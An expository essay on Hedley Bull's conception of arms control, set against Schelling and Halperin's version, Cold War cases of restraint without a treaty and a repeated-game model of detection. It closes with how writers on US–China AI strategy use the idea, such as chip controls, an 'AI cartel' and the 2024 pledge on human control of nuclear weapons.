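# Hedley Bull's conception of arms control and its use in AI strategy

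## What Bull meant by arms control in 1961

The Australian international relations scholar Hedley Bull (1932–1985) defined arms control in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) as restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments policy. This includes treaties, but also restraint without a signed agreement, as when rivals hold back from building, placing or using certain weapons. Politicians and newspapers have mostly used "arms control" more narrowly, to mean formal treaties with inspections. Writers on AI strategy, the study of how states should handle the most advanced artificial intelligence, have returned to the wider sense to argue that the United States and China could restrain themselves without a treaty.

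### The deadlock of the 1950s

In the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were both rapidly adding nuclear warheads and moving from bombs carried by aircraft to ballistic missiles. Britain had tested a bomb and France was working on one. O'Neill (2008), in *Hedley Bull and Arms Control*, describes a debate, mainly about what rational purpose such weapons could serve, that spread from governments to churches, newspapers and television. Specialists had the more specific fear that one side might plan a surprise attack, or might fire first in a crisis because it expected the other to do so. They also feared that a local fight in Europe might grow until nobody could stop it.

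The United States had made a series of proposals since 1945, including the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and the Open Skies plan for aerial inspection. Larsen writes in *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002) that years of negotiation yielded nothing tangible, chiefly because the Soviet Union objected to inspections that Western governments thought essential. In 1959 the Soviet government proposed "total disarmament". Both powers professed to want a general disarmament treaty, but in a paper for the Institute for Strategic Studies' *10th annual conference* (1968), Bull recalled the "dilatoriness and humbug" of the meetings where they discussed one.

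Bull came to this scepticism through archival research. In 1956 Philip Noel-Baker, a former British minister who had campaigned for disarmament since the 1920s, recruited him to help with a project on the arms race. Bull first read the records of the 1930s disarmament conferences to find out whether they had brought the powers closer to agreement. He found that their differences had stayed wide, and had grown as tension rose in East Asia and Central Europe. The two men stopped working together in 1957. Bull then spent most of a year in the United States, where he met Thomas Schelling, an economist who was applying bargaining theory to nuclear strategy.

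The Institute for Strategic Studies opened in London in 1958. Its first director, Alastair Buchan, chose Bull to write the institute's book on arms control and gathered a study group to criticise the drafts. *Hedley Bull* (Krepon, 2012) lists Buchan, Schelling, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, the retired British admiral Anthony Buzzard and Noel-Baker among the group's members. Bull had just published a severe review of Noel-Baker's book *The Arms Race*. The group met every few weeks in 1959 and 1960, each time to discuss a paper by Bull that was close to a finished chapter. The historian Michael Howard, in a memoir that O'Neill quotes, remembered Bull arguing that sovereign powers would go on mistrusting each other, and that the best anyone could do was to let them "distrust one another a little less".

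### The definition and its parts

According to Krepon, Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Bull added that the restraint could be "in respect of the level of armaments, their character, deployment or use".

Bull took the word "restraint" fairly strictly. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up the "hot line", a direct link for messages in a crisis. He thought it served a common interest, but in the 1968 paper he declined to class it as arms control proper because it did not restrict either side's military policy.

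In arms control, a state restrains its armaments policy, which covers more than its stock of weapons. Level is how many weapons it has. Character is what kind they are, for example whether a missile can survive an attack or is useful only to the side that fires first. Deployment is where the state puts them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, kept weapons off a continent without reducing any country's stock. Use covers such things as a promise not to fire nuclear weapons first, which Bull favoured. Larsen's paraphrase of the definition mistakenly replaces "deployment" with "development". This matters slightly because Bull did not list research and development by name, so a limit on developing a new weapon has to come under "character" or armaments policy in general.

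Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of armaments. It overlaps with arms control, since a treaty that cuts missile numbers is both, but a state can also practise arms control while adding weapons. For example, the strategists of 1960 wanted each superpower to protect its missiles in silos and submarines, which meant building more weapons. Neither side could then hope to destroy the other's force in one blow, and neither would need to fire early. The strategists regarded missile defences around cities as dangerous because such defences could weaken the threat of retaliation that kept both sides cautious.

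Bull thought arms reductions needed to be justified like any other measure. He would accept drastic disarmament as the goal only if someone could show that cutting arms promoted security better than keeping or increasing them. He also doubted that "total disarmament" differed in kind from smaller measures, since war would remain physically possible after it.

### Restraint by one state alone

The words "internationally exercised" can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, at least two states must be restraining themselves toward each other. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* takes this view, stating, "Unilateral arms control is an oxymoron." It treats arms control as a relationship in which each party decides what to do based on what it expects from the other. Because the two both compete and cooperate, they must bargain, if only tacitly. A state that disarms for reasons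 of its own does none of this. The entry allows one side to move first, provided that it aims for an outcome in which both hold back. Mehmood (2020), in *On Concept of Arms Control*, takes nearly the same position, defining the restraint as "reciprocated or induced" and rating isolated unilateral measures below carefully negotiated ones.

On the looser reading, "internationally" means that the restraint is aimed at other states and the interests one shares with them, however many states take part. The French thinker Raymond Aron included this breadth in his 1962 definition. As summarised in a course by the EUNPDC, a European non-proliferation consortium, his definition covered measures "concerted or uncoordinated, unilateral, bilateral or multilateral". Later writers switch between the two readings. Larsen first defines arms control as "any agreement among states" about their military capability,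 and soon afterwards allows that its steps may be unilateral.

Bull explained most fully what he meant by arms control in the 1968 paper, where he looked back on what he called the "new thinking" of 1960 that he, Schelling and others had developed. He wrote that, besides disarmament agreements, the new thinkers had recognised formal agreements that restrict forces without reducing them, tacit agreements, and "unilateral actions undertaken in the pursuit of common interests". He also used the phrase "unilateral arms control", though he put it in inverted commas.

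For Bull, calling a military measure arms control required showing that the state acted from a sense of interests it shared with its adversary, or at least that the measure advanced those interests. He admitted that this was sometimes difficult. Protecting one's missiles, or tightening command over them, has "a simple defence rationale", and a prudent government might do it with no thought for anyone else. Judging by motive is the more demanding test, because one must know what governments were thinking. Judging by effect alone would allow a state to practise arms control by accident, although the word "restraint" suggests a deliberate choice.

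If a state moves its missiles into hardened silos and expects nothing in return, because it believes that both sides are safer when neither has a reason to fire first, the move counts as arms control under Bull's definition. It does not count under the definition in *Arms Control and Arms Race*, because the state has no mutual limit in prospect. Bull was not wholly consistent here, since the hot line did not meet his definition because it restricted nothing, and a silo restricts nothing either. A second encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, is closer to Bull's view. It includes unilateral decisions among the methods of arms control and distinguishes them from "unilateral neglect", as when the United States let its army and navy shrink after the Civil War. But it requires only a conscious decision, while Bull also required a shared interest.

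The 1968 passages came seven years after the book, and Bull's views had changed by then. He now ranked unilateral action above the pursuit of agreements, and tacit agreements above formal ones, and he complained that the new thinking had nowhere spelt this out. Only the ranking was new, however, since he credited the new thinking itself with including tacit and unilateral measures. In a 1983 article that O'Neill summarises, he again listed the core ideas of 1958–61, and one of the five was that arms control covers more of military policy than formal agreements do. The looser reading therefore fits Bull's view better, provided it keeps the condition about shared interests.

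Bull was not a unilateralist in the British sense of the time, when the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament wanted Britain to give up its bomb whatever other countries did. He sided with Schelling's "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization" rather than Erich Fromm's "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", both of which appeared in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*.

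Bull had more difficulty with tacit agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had both refrained from fighting each other directly, using nuclear weapons in war and raising military spending to Second World War levels. Bull wrote that this did not mean they had agreed to refrain, since perhaps neither had wanted to do these things. He considered each power's close attention to the other's military moves central to the peace between them, but conceded that there was "little hard evidence about what actually goes on".

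### Security, economy and morality

Bull discussed three reasons for wanting arms control: it may increase international security and stop a drift to war, it may free economic resources that armaments would otherwise waste, and it may end the moral wrong of preparing for war. Larsen presents all three as objectives that Bull held. Bull's other writings support that reading for security but offer little support for the other two.

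Bull called security "the overriding objective" and subordinated both defence and disarmament to it. His 1968 paper mentions money only among the "possible economic benefits" of a halt in the nuclear build-up. In the same paper, he judged that the 1960s had made the world safer, even though the two powers had enlarged their arsenals and spent more on them. If he had considered saving money an aim in its own right, he would have had to judge the decade a partial failure.

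Bull examined the moral argument and partly respected it, but he did not rest his case on it. He wanted leaders to keep saying that military force is repugnant and that states keep it only out of necessity, and he came to think that using nuclear weapons first would be morally wrong. But he could not have accepted that preparing for war is wrong as such, because a state that keeps weapons for deterrence is preparing for war in order to prevent it. According to O'Neill, Bull argued in his review of Noel-Baker that the frightfulness of nuclear weapons deterred war, and that making war less frightful would make it more probable.

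### Arms races and political conflict

Bull wrote in 1961 that arms races generally arise from political conflicts, "are kept alive by them, and subside with them". Campaigners for disarmament, by contrast, held that armaments were themselves the main cause of instability and war. If Bull was right, an agreement that removes weapons while the political conflict continues leaves both sides with strong reasons to rearm.

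In the passages that Krepon quotes, Bull allowed that certain kinds, levels or deployments of arms make a decision for war more likely than others, and that an arms race can take directions that weaken security. Arms control addresses these dangers. Rearranging missiles cannot end a rivalry between two governments, but it can remove a reason to launch them in a panic.

In Bull's view, arms control depends on politics at every stage. States will start and maintain a system of restraint only under certain political conditions, and no system can insulate a military situation from later changes in what states want. Bull wrote that "there are no technical means of excluding the political factor." A government that has kept to a limit for ten years can still abandon it.

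Bull said in the 1968 paper that this applies to treaties as much as to unwritten restraint, because states' decisions about how to use their arms determine international security, and agreements are "at best a means of influencing these decisions". Doing without a treaty is therefore a smaller loss than it might seem, but Bull thought that a treaty still adds a legal inhibition to whatever else holds a state back, and gives each party a more exact idea of the other's intentions. He also observed that the superpowers had not managed to end their rounds of competitive nuclear testing until they signed the test ban of 1963.

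If arms races subside along with political conflicts, as Bull held, a critic can object that arms control succeeds only once it is no longer needed. *Arms Control and Arms Race* includes this among the standing criticisms and gives the example of the 1991 American-Soviet strategic arms treaty, whose deep cuts had been out of reach in the hostile decades before. Bull's answer was that rivals did not have to settle their conflict first. However hostile the United States and the Soviet Union might be, he wrote in 1961, both were vitally interested in preventing general war, and that single common interest could support limited measures. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, likewise distinguishes him from those who think agreement prudent only after the conflict is over. Bull's answer applies only where rivals share such an interest and both governments recognize it.

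### Schelling and Halperin's version

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in the same year as Bull's book. They defined arms control as "all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies", whereas Bull's definition refers to restraint. Cooperation is the wider term in that it would include the hot line, but it seems narrower in that it requires two parties. Schelling and Halperin did not insist on that requirement. On Mehmood's reading, they meant restraint that a rival's conduct induces as well as restraint that both sides exchange. Schelling later recalled, in a passage reproduced in Larsen's *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009), that many of the ideas bore on "the unilateral shaping of military forces". Bull also described arms control as cooperation between antagonistic states, so the difference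 in wording matters little.

The American definition limits arms control to cooperation "between potential enemies", while Bull's "internationally" also covers restraint among many states, including allies and neutrals, such as the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. His definition also lists what states may restrain, where the American one uses only the general word "military".

The two books agree on the first aim of arms control but differ on the others. Schelling and Halperin wanted to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Avoiding war corresponds to Bull's aim of security. Unlike Bull, they adopted saving costs as an aim and left out morality. Bull did not include limiting the damage of a war, and he was wary of anything that made nuclear war look bearable, though by 1968 he too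 was urging the superpowers to work out how they might keep a war limited.

Krepon finds that Bull's conclusions echo those of Schelling and Halperin, which is unsurprising because Schelling was in the study group. Gallagher sees a larger difference. She argues that Schelling and Halperin thought the risk of nuclear war depended mainly on the technical features of each side's forces and treated political relations as outside their analysis, while Bull held that nobody could answer the technical questions apart from the political ones. She bases part of this contrast on his later work, especially *The Anarchical Society* (1977), but his 1961 passages on political conflict already suggest the same view.

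By 1968 Bull openly criticised the movement he had helped to start. He wrote that the new thinking had been "deeply infected with optimism, especially the optimism of the social sciences in America". He recalled the British diplomat Con O'Neill warning the institute's 1960 conference that the hopes people were placing in logic and mathematics might prove as illusory as an earlier generation's hopes for the moral transformation of mankind. He also asked whether stabilising the balance of terror, as the new thinkers had set out to do, should remain the first object of arms control.

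According to Gallagher, Bull thought that restraint lasts only if the states under it regard the terms as fair, because a state that accepts a limit out of weakness, or because a stronger power has forced it to, will evade or overturn it as soon as it can. The American logic, as she describes it, has no similar point about fairness.

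## How restraint without a treaty worked in the Cold War

A state that holds back without a treaty has no text to appeal to if its rival fails to do the same, and usually no right to send inspectors. Schelling described a possible substitute for both in "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization", his 1960 paper in *Daedalus*. One government holds back from something and makes plain that it will continue to do so only as long as the other does the same. This is reciprocal restraint, and its main sanction, Schelling wrote, is "the expectation that each will abstain only if the other does".

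Neither government has to trust the other. Schelling thought that a pretence of trust could even hinder the arrangement, because both have to see clearly that it rests on self-interest. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated and distrusted one another still kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass.

### What each side must be able to see

Treaty negotiators can write down fine distinctions, such as a ban on nuclear tests above a certain size, but two governments that only watch each other's conduct will struggle to settle on the same limit. Schelling therefore expected their limits to be all-or-nothing, or to follow an obvious boundary such as a border, a coast or a line of latitude. In a local war, both sides could recognise a limit that ruled out all use of nuclear weapons far more easily than one that restricted their number or targets. A simple limit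 may suit one side better than the other, but Schelling thought its arbitrariness could make it easier to accept, since neither side had dictated it.

Some restraint is hard to recognise. Suppose the United States moved more of its missiles to the safety of submarines, but only if the Soviet Union did the same. Soviet planners might see only more missiles. Schelling noticed that the limits the two powers already kept mostly concerned what they did with their weapons rather than what they owned. For example, their patrolling bombers stayed on their own side of certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

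Each side also has to notice a breach. Long before satellites, governments detected some breaches through military attachés, spies and careful reading. According to the encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, the Allies discovered in the mid-1920s that Germany had kept a general staff, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. They learned this from the telephone book of the German military headquarters, which listed the offices and their functions.

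Information about a rival's weapons can limit an arms race even when nobody is cheating. Schelling imagined two powers that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If each knows the other's total, both can stop at a modest number, but if neither knows, each has to build against its worst guess. Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, describe the wider problem as the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety, a neighbour takes this as a threat and arms in reply, and both spend more.

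### A worked example

A repeated game with invented numbers shows how soon a breach has to be detected. In each period, two rival states choose whether to hold back or arm. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both arm. A state that arms while the other holds back gets 4. Each state values the next period at *d* times the present one, where *d* lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient state.

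Suppose one state arms secretly, and its rival takes *k* periods to notice and then arms for good. The cheat gets 4 in each of the first *k* periods and 1 in every period after that. Adding up the two streams gives:

- holding back for ever: 3 / (1 − *d*)
- cheating: (4 − 3*d*^*k*) / (1 − *d*)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*^*k*, which means *d*^*k* ≥ 1/3. Here *d* measures a government's patience, and *k* is the number of periods its rival takes to notice cheating. At *d* = 0.9, *d*^*k* is about 0.35 for ten periods and 0.31 for eleven, so the rival must notice within ten. A less patient government, with *d* = 0.7, would cheat unless its rival could notice within three.

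The threshold of 1/3 is a cheat's gain per period while undetected (4 − 3) divided by its loss per period once the rival responds (4 − 1). If the reward for arming alone were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would be 7/9, and at *d* = 0.9 the rival would have only two periods to detect the cheating and respond. Schelling saw that this reward might rise when both sides have few weapons, because a small secret stock then counts for more.

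Two other changes to the example matter for the Cold War cases. If arming alone were worth less than 3, neither state would want to cheat, and monitoring would make no difference. If a state came to value both states arming at 3 or more, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it, and restraint would collapse however good the monitoring was. The example also assumes that the rival can still arm on equal terms once it notices a breach. If the breach had already settled the contest by then, it would go unpunished.

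In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) identified similar conditions from three historical case studies. He found that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when governments do not think relative gains matter, when they look far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. In the game, these conditions correspond to a small reward for arming alone, a high *d*, and a low *k*.

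### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet government accepted a week later. The United States then hurried through a series of tests in Nevada that ended on 30 October. The next day the United States and Britain stopped testing for a year, on condition that their instruments detected no Soviet explosion, as Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported. Testing at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan stopped in November. In 1959 the two Western governments extended their pause to the end of December, and according to Time the Soviet Union announced the following day that it would not resume testing until another country did.

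Schelling called the moratorium on nuclear testing a genuine instance of arms control, even though nobody had signed an agreement. He doubted that public opinion fully explained it, and thought it was partly because each government would probably resume testing if the other did. He also thought such limits should be simple, and this one was, since any nuclear explosion would break it.

Each side monitored the other with its own instruments. These were almost certain to detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but could miss a small one underground, and scientists had recently found a way to muffle its shock waves, known as decoupling. Schelling judged that both powers had probably kept to the moratorium, "except possibly for the most easily disguised tests". The difficulty of detecting small underground tests also delayed a permanent treaty, because the United States wanted inspections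 on Soviet soil. Bowdoin College's *Echoes of the Steppe* attributes the Soviet refusal to fear that inspectors would expose exaggerated claims about the country's arsenal.

In late 1959, while the testing moratorium was in force, Bull published "The Arms Race and the Banning of Nuclear Tests" (reprinted in O'Neill and Schwartz 1987). He asked what good a ban would do and what stood in its way.

The pause did the Americans little harm at first, since they had just finished a batch of tests, but the disadvantages grew with time. Weapons designers on both sides wanted to resume. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on Eisenhower and then on Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. By July 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Americans favoured testing by two to one, and Kennedy was already studying whether to resume. The Soviet Union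 was behind in strategic weapons and had more to gain from testing. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the American arms control agency, concluded that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 apparently led to significant advances in warhead design. They thought the largest explosion was meant mainly to make American leaders feel vulnerable. It is therefore unlikely that either government would have stopped for nearly three years if the other had kept testing.

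The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began on 1 September. It set off 31 explosions in three months, including one of 58 megatons. The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (quoted in Real Time 1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*).

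The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, so poor detection did not end it. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret, which the moratorium did not forbid, and this gave it almost eight months in which it alone tested in the atmosphere. In the game, *k* should therefore include the time a state needs to respond to a violation as well as the time it needs to notice one.

Even so, Soviet leaders resumed testing, knowing that the Americans would follow. They had apparently come to prefer both sides testing to neither. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) points to the weapons establishments and to the political tension that peaked when the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, while Bowdoin College puts more weight on the deadlock over inspection. The deadlock explains why there was no treaty, but it had existed for most of the moratorium, so the Soviet wish for new warheads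 and the Berlin crisis better explain why the Soviets broke the moratorium in 1961.

### The cuts in fissile material, 1964

Nuclear weapons use fissile materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, as their explosives. Early in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a one-quarter cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors, hoping other countries would follow. He also offered to shut more plants if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides".

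On 20 April he announced a further cut, to be carried out over four years. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American cuts totaled 20 percent for plutonium and 40 percent for enriched uranium. Khrushchev announced Soviet reductions on the same day, and Britain joined in.

The two leaders had arranged this through private messages, so it was closer to an informal agreement than the test moratorium had been. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to make less enriched uranium. He gave no figure for the uranium, and said that the Soviet Union would decide the amount in light of what all the NATO countries produced. He described the step as useful but limited, and "not a disarmament measure". He suggested using the same method of "mutual example" next to reduce foreign troops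 in Germany.

There was no inspection. Johnson had suggested that the United States might open some of its closed plants to inspectors. When an American official remarked that Khrushchev's reply had ignored this, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to notes in the State Department's documentary volume *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The uranium cut was also the sort of limit Schelling had expected to work badly, since it was a matter of degree and took place inside secret plants.

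The United States gave up almost nothing by making its cuts. Johnson soon spoke of "unneeded nuclear materials", and he had ordered the first reductions before the Soviet Union offered any. He would probably have made most of the cuts anyway. The Soviet motive is less certain. Bloomfield and colleagues observed that the announcement placed no formal restraint on Moscow and did not seem to upset the military balance. They thought Soviet leaders mainly wanted to slow the growth of American strength and discourage missile defences, which would have needed large amounts of fissile material for their warheads. If so, the Soviet Union was at least trying to influence American policy.

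Bull's condition about shared interests is hard to apply here. Both powers had some interest in avoiding a race in missile defences, but a government that stops making what it does not need may only be avoiding waste.

The arrangement had no clear end. The Soviet Union had given no figure for uranium and there were no inspectors, so the United States could hardly have shown that the Soviets had broken their pledge. Khrushchev also lost office that autumn.

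### The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range arms for use on the battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells and depth charges. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove those carried on its surface ships and attack submarines. Without waiting for negotiations, he challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures on 5 October. Bush added further steps on 28 January 1992, and the next day Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's pledges for Russia. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal".

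The pledges went much further than the cuts of 1964. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date. Koch reports that the whole American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. But the pledges were not legally binding and included no means of verification, and NTI warns that it is hard to tell whether the countries have kept them.

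The weapons had lost much of their purpose by then. The United States had kept many of them in Europe to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that dissolved in July 1991. Bush would probably have withdrawn many whatever Gorbachev did. The Soviet state was falling apart and had its own reasons to bring scattered warheads under tighter control. Still, Gorbachev answered within eight days, which suggests that Bush's announcement affected at least the timing of the Soviet cuts and perhaps their size.

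In a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, the former American defence official Eric Edelman connects the successes of these years to politics. He argues that agreement became relatively easy once the ideological conflict had gone, and that relations declined steeply after 2003. The tactical pledges had no inspectors to record whether they were kept as relations worsened. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces did have inspectors, but Edelman writes that around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop missiles the treaty prohibited, and the United States left it in 2019.

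### Why some restraint lasted and some broke

The quality of monitoring does not explain the difference. The test moratorium was the easiest of the three restraints to check, yet only it plainly broke. Nobody could verify the cuts of 1964 or the withdrawals of 1991–92, and neither ended in an open breach.

The size of the temptation explains more. In 1961 both powers had weapons they wanted to test, and one of them thought it could gain a good deal by going first. In 1964 the United States was giving up material it did not need, and in 1991 both sides were giving up weapons that had lost most of their use. These two later cases match the version of the game in which arming alone yields less than 3 and detection does not matter. They are weak evidence for Schelling's mechanism because the threat of retaliation was hardly needed. The moratorium, which lasted two years and ten months, is a better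 test of the mechanism.

Political relations also differed across the three cases, as Bull would have expected. The moratorium broke down during the Berlin crisis, while the cuts of 1964 came in a period of détente and the withdrawals of 1991–92 came as the Cold War ended. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of politics from that of temptation, and the two are connected, since a government that expects war has more use for new weapons.

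The 1963 test ban, which Bull credited with ending competitive testing, required less restraint than the moratorium had, so it is weak evidence that only a treaty can make demanding restraint last. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. According to ACDA, the American arms control agency, the negotiators left out underground tests because they could make no further progress on them. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore go on developing warheads. Each also signed after carrying out a large round of tests, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders by then saw an advantage in stopping further American tests in the atmosphere.

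## How writers on AI strategy use Bull's idea

Writers on AI strategy often recommend restraint without a treaty, but few cite Bull for the idea. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of military AI, space and cyber technology, makes the most direct use of him. It quotes his definition in full, calls it "classic", and gives a broader definition alongside it that is close to Schelling and Halperin's. The study then turns to treaties that protect civilians, such as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and makes little further use of Bull.

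*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions Bull only in an endnote. The note lists his 1976 essay "Arms Control and World Order" among alternative definitions of arms control, next to works by Schelling and Halperin, Henry Kissinger and others. Lamberth and Scharre repeated the list when they adapted the report as a journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites a later book by Schelling but neither Bull nor Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*. That volume, from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

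Newcomers to the field were more likely to meet the idea through the American book, by Schelling and Halperin. In *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI and international security, Zwetsloot (2018) called it the best and most readable introduction to arms control strategy. The list's arms control readings include nothing by Bull, although they include part of Gallagher's article, which discusses him. Krepon gives three reasons why Bull is less well known in general: he worked in Britain while the main debate was in the United States, his book appeared at about the same time as Schelling and Halperin's, and his prose was much denser than theirs.

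Bull's later essays have had some influence on proposals for "behavioural arms control" between the United States and China. Under these proposals, the two countries would informally promise to avoid dangerous actions, such as attacking early-warning satellites or letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, without limiting the number of weapons. In 1976 Bull observed that Soviet-American arms control also helped both powers keep their privileged position, which gives smaller countries a reason to be suspicious of similar agreements between the United States and China. In 1980 he added that great powers could not expect special rights unless they performed special duties. This argument might appeal to a Chinese government that wants recognition as a responsible power.

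### Agreements and restraint

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as "agreements that states make" to limit weapons at any stage, from the first research to use in war. This improves on Bull's list in one respect, since he did not name research and development. Many proposed limits on AI would apply while a company is training a system, before anyone has put it in a weapon. But read literally, their definition excludes restraint without an agreement, which Bull's includes.

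Their own evidence does not fit their definition well. They report that tacit restraint has sometimes worked, as when the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. CNAS calls such cases "tacit agreements", which brings its view close to Bull's. But that term does not fit another of their examples, Germany's withdrawal of its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, because Germany acted alone, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one. Even Bull's definition may not cover this case, because Germany seems to have been protecting its own men rather than pursuing an interest it shared with its enemies.

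Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that the legal status of an agreement has little effect on its success. States have broken binding treaties, especially in wartime, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement to limit missile exports, has had some success. In their view, states comply mainly because they fear others will answer a breach in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

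The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows how fragile such restraint can be. Hitler at first refrained from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, and the restraint lasted about a year. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Both sides were strongly tempted to bomb, so this is a harder test of reciprocity than the fissile material cuts of 1964. The wars Morrow studied are less informative about peacetime restraint without a treaty, because he was examining how states kept or broke written rules. Lamberth and Scharre themselves think formal agreements help states see what they expect of one another, which was also one of Bull's reasons for valuing treaties.

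They think AI arms control is difficult mainly because AI has many civilian uses, it changes rapidly, and outsiders can't easily check software. A weapon with advanced AI may look just like one without it, and a government could change the software as soon as inspectors left. They therefore suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, which fits Schelling's view that rivals would keep to simple, visible limits. States worried about swarms of small AI-guided drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Governments could also set rules for how uncrewed ships operate near other vessels.

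Computer chips are another visible target, because companies train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. But a model needs far less computing power to run than to train, and thieves can copy a trained model. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result. In image recognition, the amount needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

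Lamberth and Scharre favour American controls on chip exports to China and want Chinese firms to remain dependent on American technology. Such controls may slow Chinese AI, but they are not arms control in Bull's sense, because the United States restricts its rival's capabilities and not its own. On Gallagher's account of Bull, China would also have strong reason to escape a limit that a stronger power had forced on it. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge part of this danger when they warn that export controls could speed up the growth of supply chains that avoid American technology.

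### The "dead zone" and the AI cartel

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about traditional arms control. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are so alike and so intertwined that inspectors could check whether a country was obeying a limit only by seeing its economic and military secrets. This was less of a problem for nuclear inspectors, because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces.

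Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI and stop trying to limit AI as such. They point out that governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while the rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily distinguish the two.

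A small "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would do the same for AI on purpose. Its members would mark military systems with digital watermarks, run them on separate hardware and submit to audits. They would provide military AI to other countries only if those countries followed the same standards. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as access to government customers. They doubt that the United States and China could do this by themselves, because too many other governments and firms have advanced AI.

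Much of Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would count as arms control under Bull's definition, although they present it as an alternative to traditional arms control and do not mention him. Members would accept limits on the character of their weapons to reduce deception and keep later restraint possible. The cartel would also illustrate his 1976 complaint, because its members would write stricter rules for outsiders than for themselves.

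The plan depends on demanding assumptions, which Vaynman and Volpe set out. One is that a state that cheats would gain only a fairly small advantage and could not keep it secret for long. Another is that the first state to build AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. These assumptions match the conditions for restraint in the repeated game. Vaynman and Volpe think AI is likely to meet them because private companies publicise their advances and China has stayed close behind the United States.

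### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, Reuters reported. In San Francisco in November 2023, they had agreed to keep talking about the risks of emerging technology. Their arms control officials met that month, and talks in January 2024 included military officers. China had until then mostly avoided bilateral arms control talks with the United States, although it belongs to more than a dozen multilateral agreements.

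The 2024 statement is an informal agreement, and it fits Bull's definition fairly well. It concerns how each country commands its nuclear weapons and might come to use them, and both governments have an interest in avoiding a war that a machine starts by mistake. Unlike the hot line, it also restricts policy. The limit is simple, as Schelling recommended, but it is harder to say what human control requires. For example, an officer who has five minutes to approve a launch that an AI system recommends still formally makes the decision.

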